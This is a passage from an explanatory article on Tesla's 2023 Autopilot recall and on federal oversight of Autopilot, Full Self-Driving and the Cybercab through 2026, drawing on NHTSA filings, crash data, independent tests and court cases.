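Tesla's update had five parts. NHTSA later matched each to a problem in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

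| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers could cancel Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, an accidental steering override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | The car demands more attention as it approaches traffic lights and stop signs there. |
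| Some drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they turned Autopilot on | The car monitors them more closely in the first moments. |
| Drivers could stop paying attention later | The car suspends Autopilot for a week after three or five lockouts, depending on whether it has a cabin camera. |
| Warnings were easy to miss | Model 3 and Model Y cars show them in larger text, higher on the screen. |

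Cars with a cabin camera and newer Autopilot computers got the update first. On cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off until the owner turned it on. None of the five changes dealt with skids. Tesla released a separate update for skids outside the recall.

The suspension was probably the toughest of the changes. Teslarati's *Tesla release notes detail remedies to address NHTSA Autopilot "recall"* reproduced the rule for the first cars to get the update. It allowed five lockouts, and McGee had 23 in three months. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who later served as an expert for the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, thought the recall update would "probably" have prevented the crash because McGee would have been suspended that day.

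The update still let a driver with a clean record turn Autopilot on in the same place. In its filing, Tesla had promised "additional checks" outside controlled-access highways, and for a few days it was unclear whether that meant a restriction, as Fortune (2023) reported. Tesla said on its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* (2023), that neither the recall nor the remedy would disable Autosteer.

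#### Whether the article prompted the recall

The chronology in Tesla's filing makes it very unlikely that The Post's investigation caused the recall, which came two days later. NHTSA began presenting its tentative conclusions to Tesla on October 16, and the two sides met several times before December 4. Tesla decided on the recall on December 5. By midday on December 7, three days before the article came out, it was installing the new software in cars at the factory.

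The reporting deadline can explain the filing date. Tesla filed on December 12, the last of the five working days it had to report the defect after its decision on December 5. This chronology comes from Tesla, but NHTSA's letter independently gives October 16 as the start of the meetings. The Post's reporters were already interviewing officials in October, so Tesla and the agency may have known that a story was coming. Nothing in either document suggests that the story influenced them, and the agency's main crash analysis ended with August 2023.

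Crash data had a clearer influence on the recall. The crash reports that NHTSA had required since 2021 helped the agency build its case, according to MPR News (2025). Siddiqui and Merrill had used the same reports for their June count, so the newspaper and the agency relied partly on the same evidence.

### The case that oversight was weak

After the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown, the NTSB asked for limits on where drivers could use such systems. In 2019 Jeremy Banner died in a very similar crash in Florida, when his Tesla, on Autopilot, went under a truck crossing the highway. The board's 2020 report on the crash blamed the truck driver and Banner's overreliance on Autopilot. For the first time, it also cited NHTSA, for failing to develop a way to restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, wrote to Musk in August 2021 and later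 said she never got an answer. In her interview with The Post, recounted in CleanTechnica's *Washington Post Asks Why Tesla Autopilot Can Be Used In Places Where* (2023), she asked of NHTSA, "How many more people have to die before you take action as an agency?"

More than seven years passed between Brown's death and the recall. NHTSA looks slow compared with the regulators of planes and railroads, though they had delays of their own. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the type's second fatal crash, in March 2019, but it had let the plane keep flying after the first. When a train collision killed 25 people in Chatsworth, California, in 2008, Congress took about a month to require systems that stop trains automatically on many lines. The railroads didn't finish installing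 them until 2020. NHTSA had no power to approve Autopilot in advance, though it could have written a standard for such systems and by 2023 had not.

Steven Cliff, who ran NHTSA until 2022, told The Post that the agency could seem too cautious but had been aggressive under him, and pointed to the crash-reporting order. He said it can take years to turn data into a final rule. He also saw no reason for Autopilot to work where Tesla had not designed it to, since the car has navigation and can detect whether it is on an interstate. Ford and General Motors already restricted their comparable systems to roads they had mapped.

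NHTSA replied that verifying that drivers use systems like Autopilot only in the conditions the systems were designed for would be too complex and resource-intensive, and might not solve the problem. It preferred to focus on keeping drivers engaged. Its doubt that verification would solve the problem has some support, because a highway-only rule would have prevented none of the 16 emergency-vehicle crashes. Its objection about complexity and resources is less convincing. Checking every company's system on every road would be a large job, but Tesla could have put the limit in its software, and NHTSA could have tested that on a sample of cars. Homendy was also skeptical, saying that agencies and industries often call her board's recommendations impossible until more people die.

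Siddiqui gave his view on PBS NewsHour on December 13, in an interview published by Brangham and Hastings. When Brangham suggested that nobody could really make drivers stay alert, Siddiqui answered, "There is a way. I don't know if there's a regulatory will." He thought NHTSA preferred voluntary compliance and did not want to be seen imposing a restriction. He also predicted that Tesla's new warnings would not fully keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, and Tesla's recall page supports that prediction.

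His remark about the agency's will is a judgment of its motives and is harder to confirm. NHTSA may have wanted a stricter remedy and doubted it could win one. By settling, it avoided a court fight and got an update to many of the cars within weeks. Siddiqui was more careful when he described other people's opinions. He said critics wanted to make sure the recall was not "lip service".

Matthew Wansley, who teaches at the Cardozo School of Law, called the recall a "missed opportunity" in *Recalling Almost Every Tesla in America Won't Fix Safety Issues, Experts Say*, a Washington Post story from December 16, 2023. He said he had yet to hear an argument for letting people use Autopilot on roads that could have cross traffic. Tesla argued that drivers are safer when they can choose for themselves, but it had published no figures for those roads. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut thought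 regulators should have required bigger changes to the software, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Recall Won't Fix Autopilot Problems, Critics Say*.

Cummings was milder at first, calling the recall "a good initial step" with much left to do, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Critics*. By January, she said in George Mason University's *Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles to fix its Autopilot system* (2024) that Tesla's problems would not end until it limited where drivers could use the system and improved the car's ability to detect obstacles. She thought drivers see the car do fairly well, get a false sense of security and stop paying attention. If she is right, louder warnings address only part of the problem, because drivers learn to ignore them when the car performs well most of the time.

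Homendy welcomed the recall but wondered how NHTSA would verify a voluntary fix. The agency's spokeswoman, Veronica Morales, said the law made Tesla responsible for a remedy that fully addressed the defect, and that NHTSA would test several Teslas at its center in Ohio. Four months later, the agency opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate.

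## Whether the recall worked, and federal oversight from 2024 to 2026

Consumer Reports was testing an updated Model S within a week of the recall. Kelly Funkhouser, its associate director of vehicle technology, could still use Autopilot on roads that weren't controlled-access highways, Fortune reported. She found the other changes hard to test because Tesla had been vague about them. She welcomed the larger warning text but thought the software still did too little to prevent misuse, according to techyes' *Tesla's autopilot fix doesn't go far enough* (2023).

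In a later test, Consumer Reports covered the cabin camera while the driver kept one hand on the wheel. The car neither limited Autopilot nor warned the driver to pay attention, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*. Funkhouser said a driver holding the wheel could be asleep and get no warning.

*Even after a recall, Tesla's Autopilot does dumb, dangerous things*, by Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler, compares drives in his family's leased Model Y over the same San Francisco route before and after the update. On one street with traffic lights, he could keep his hands off the wheel for 75 seconds before the update and 60 seconds after it. The updated car steered itself through two stop signs without slowing, and warned him before only one of them. It shut Autopilot off once for inattention, but he could turn it back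 on shortly afterward.

Fowler showed that an updated car would still steer itself on a city street while displaying a stop sign on its screen. Running the stop signs was not a malfunction, because Autosteer did not include stop-sign control, which Tesla sells as part of Full Self-Driving (FSD). With only one drive on each version, the 15-second difference in the timing of warnings could be chance.

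He also put a sticker over the cabin camera. Autosteer still switched on, though it warned him more often about his hands. That fits with what Consumer Reports found. With the camera covered, the car has to rely on the steering wheel, so it warns drivers only when their hands are off it.

Senator Blumenthal told Fowler that the recall needed a recall. NHTSA would not comment on Fowler's results, but its spokeswoman, Veronica Morales, told him that the agency "does not preapprove remedies" and would monitor crash data.

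### The closing report

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation that had begun with the emergency-vehicle crashes. It did so because Tesla had recalled every car with Autopilot, but it had not cleared the system. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The same day, it opened a recall query to find out whether the recall's update had closed that gap.

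The 14 deaths that NHTSA counted against Autopilot came from 13 crashes. Investigators excluded another 489 crashes, 16 of them fatal. They had too little information to decide on four of those fatal crashes, and one involved the test version of FSD. The 14 deaths therefore include only cases that NHTSA could assess and thought relevant, and the true number may be higher.

Investigators could tell how the driver had responded in 135 crashes. NHTSA reported that in 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The agency also said the name Autopilot could lead people to trust the system too much. Competitors tended to use words such as "assist".

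The report described two crashes in detail. In the first, a Tesla hit a boy leaving a school bus in North Carolina in March 2023. Siddiqui and Merrill had opened their story on the 736 crashes with this collision. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the boy in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the second, a Model Y hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. That crash closely resembled those that killed Joshua Brown in 2016 and Jeremy Banner in 2019.

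### The recall query

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives three main reasons the agency doubted the remedy. Updated cars had kept crashing, the agency's early tests had raised concerns, and part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse.

By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes involving cars with the update, and it had recorded no injuries or deaths in them. The table uses NHTSA's counts to compare these crashes with the 467 from the closed investigation.

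| Type of crash | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car skidded on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver canceled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crashes hardly changed. If the update had mainly helped inattentive drivers, frontal collisions should have become a smaller share, but 20 crashes are too few to rule out such an effect. If the update had halved frontal collisions and left the other two types unchanged, they would make up about 29% of the total, or roughly six in 20. Chance alone would still produce nine or more frontal collisions about one time in ten.

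In the year to August 2023, NHTSA found 216 crashes of these three types, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall average fewer than five a month. This lower rate doesn't establish that the recall worked, because the update reached cars gradually, companies often learn of crashes late, and the agency called its own analysis preliminary. A fair comparison needs the miles cars drove on Autopilot with and without the update.

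In a letter dated May 6, 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for a weekly count of those miles. Explaining its concerns, the agency said it had covered the cabin camera in tests at its Ohio research center and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Fowler and Consumer Reports had noticed the same weakness, though the test reveals little about cars whose cameras work normally.

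The single-pull setting was the optional part of the remedy. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could switch it on and off while driving. Another part of the remedy changed how sensitively the car monitored drivers just after they turned Autopilot on. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce skids and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. The agency had raised both problems before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had not addressed them in it.

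NHTSA also asked how Tesla had designed the remedy, including whether the company had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent and whether it had tested the changes on people. Tesla was laying off about a tenth of its workforce at the time, and the agency asked it to list every job that involved evaluating human behavior and to say whether those jobs still existed.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, thought the letter confirmed that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy" to satisfy the agency. He told Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, that other carmakers would start issuing inadequate fixes if NHTSA did not respond forcefully. The optional setting supports his criticism, since a remedy that owners must find and switch on will not help most owners who never look for it. The letter gives less support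 to his view of Tesla's motives, because the agency was still asking questions and had not reached findings.

Missy Cummings saw the letter as a sign that the government was responding to criticism. She was less hopeful about driver monitoring, because drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away."

#### Tesla's answers and the query's status

Tesla sent its first answers on July 1, 2024, and asked the agency to keep all of them confidential. No public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In August the company got another week, until September 4, to supply attachments about the updates it had left out of the recall (NHTSA, 2024). Companies can legally protect business secrets this way, but outsiders therefore can't use these answers to check whether crashes became rarer per mile after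 the update.

The recall query still appears to be open in December 2026, as no closing notice has been found. That is more than 31 months after it began, and NHTSA's target is eight months. The agency has therefore not ruled publicly on whether the remedy was adequate.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had delivered the software to 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

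### The Huang settlement and the Key Largo verdict

In April 2024, the month NHTSA opened the query, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, who died in the 2018 crash in California. The settlement came just before the trial was to begin, and its terms are confidential. Siddiqui had reported on testimony in the case, but no jury considered it because of the settlement.

The Key Largo case did reach a jury. On August 1, 2025, jurors in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible. They set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's share and the punitive damages make up the $243 million verdict.

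The jury rejected Tesla's position that responsibility lay with the driver, McGee, but still assigned him most of it. The jury also decided whether there was a defect, which the recall had left open, but only for one car in one crash. McGee was driving in 2019 with software more than four years older than the recall update, so the verdict is not evidence about whether the update worked.

Later that month, The Post reported how the plaintiffs had obtained some of their most important evidence, data showing what the car had detected before the crash. Tesla had said it did not have this detailed data from the car's computer. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered it from the computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The company denied hiding anything.

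Tesla's delay in producing the data could have been an honest mistake, but the episode still showed how hard it can be to assign blame after a crash. The company being sued often has the best evidence, and most families can't hire someone to extract it from a damaged car.

Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, so the award stood and Tesla's only remaining option was to appeal.

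### Job cuts at the agency

In February 2025, The Post was first to report that the Trump administration had cut jobs at NHTSA. The agency lost about 4% of its staff, including people in the small office that dealt with automated vehicles. At the time, Musk was overseeing the government's cost-cutting effort and NHTSA was investigating his company.

That was a plain conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose the cuts to help Tesla. Across the government, the administration was dismissing recently hired employees, who had weaker job protection. The automation office was new, so it was probably more exposed than older parts of the agency.

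NHTSA also opened new investigations of Tesla within the year. The cuts may have had a slower effect by leaving fewer specialists to analyze the data. But the recall query had already passed its eight-month target before the cuts, so they can't explain all of its delay.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

The recall query covers Autopilot but not FSD, which NHTSA has examined in separate investigations. Two of these concern how the software drives. A third, which also covers Autopilot, is about whether Tesla reports crashes on time.

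#### Poor visibility

In October 2024, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas with FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency is investigating whether the car can detect when its cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla's answers had revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Investigators plan to examine Tesla's updated software for detecting poor visibility, including which cars can use it.

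These findings are relevant to Siddiqui's 2023 report that Musk had removed radar over engineers' objections. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog or glare that would keep a camera from seeing it. But radar also produces false alarms, and the agency has published nothing showing that it would have prevented these crashes.

#### Traffic laws

The second investigation began in October 2025 and covered 2.88 million cars. NHTSA had 58 reports of Teslas on FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. In six cases, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and collided with another vehicle, Xinhua reported. The agency also planned to look at how FSD handles railroad crossings, after Blumenthal and other members of Congress urged it to investigate near-collisions there.

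Tesla's February 2023 recall of FSD was meant to fix much the same behavior. Tesla has since rewritten much of the software, so the new reports may reflect either a failure of that fix or a new fault. The difference would matter to a regulator deciding whether to reopen the old recall or demand another.

NHTSA also had to wait for data in this investigation. Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but the company asked for more time to supply video and data recordings from the crashes. It said it still had to finish listing the relevant incidents and then convert the files into a readable format. NHTSA (2026) gave it until March 9, five months after the investigation began.

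#### Late crash reports

In August 2025, NHTSA began an inquiry into why Tesla had repeatedly reported crashes late. The agency wanted to know whether Tesla had fully complied with the Standing General Order and whether it had left any crashes unreported, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

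Because some crashes are reported late, the most recent months look safer than they were. This could distort a comparison of crashes before and after the recall to judge whether it worked.

Redactions are another problem. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified three more reports involving deaths in the federal records but noted that much of the detail was hidden from the public. Siddiqui and Merrill had faced the same problem in 2023.

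### Cases that went Tesla's way

In July 2026, after more than four years, NHTSA closed its investigation of phantom braking, which it had opened in 2022 soon after Siddiqui and Merrill reported a surge in complaints. Owners' descriptions had been consistent, but the agency found a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean that no defect existed. The outcome supports the reporters' account of what owners were experiencing but weakens the inference that it was a serious danger.

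The agency also closed an investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that lets an owner use a phone to call an empty car across a parking lot. Snow had blocked the cameras in at least two crashes, and another car had hit a garage gate. Electrek reported that Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. The company's habit of fixing problems wirelessly seems to have worked as intended here, although low-speed bumps in parking lots are much easier to accept than highway crashes.

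Early reports of a crash can also overstate the software's role. In June 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver had told Harris County sheriff's deputies that he was using an automated driving assistance system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Such a claim may be mistaken or an excuse, so investigators need the car's data to check it. In July 2026, the NTSB found that the driver in a fatal crash had overridden FSD beforehand. This finding supports Tesla's argument that drivers cause some of the crashes blamed on its software, though investigators still have to ask how the system responded to the override.

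### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so no driver can override it. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, after certifying that they met every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining the technical data behind the certification and how much it depends on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply to such a car.

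The inquiry is about compliance, not how well the Cybercab drives, but it tests the same self-certification system under which Tesla sold Autopilot. Tesla could answer criticism of Autopilot by pointing to the driver's duty to watch the road, but a Cybercab passenger has no such duty and no brake pedal.
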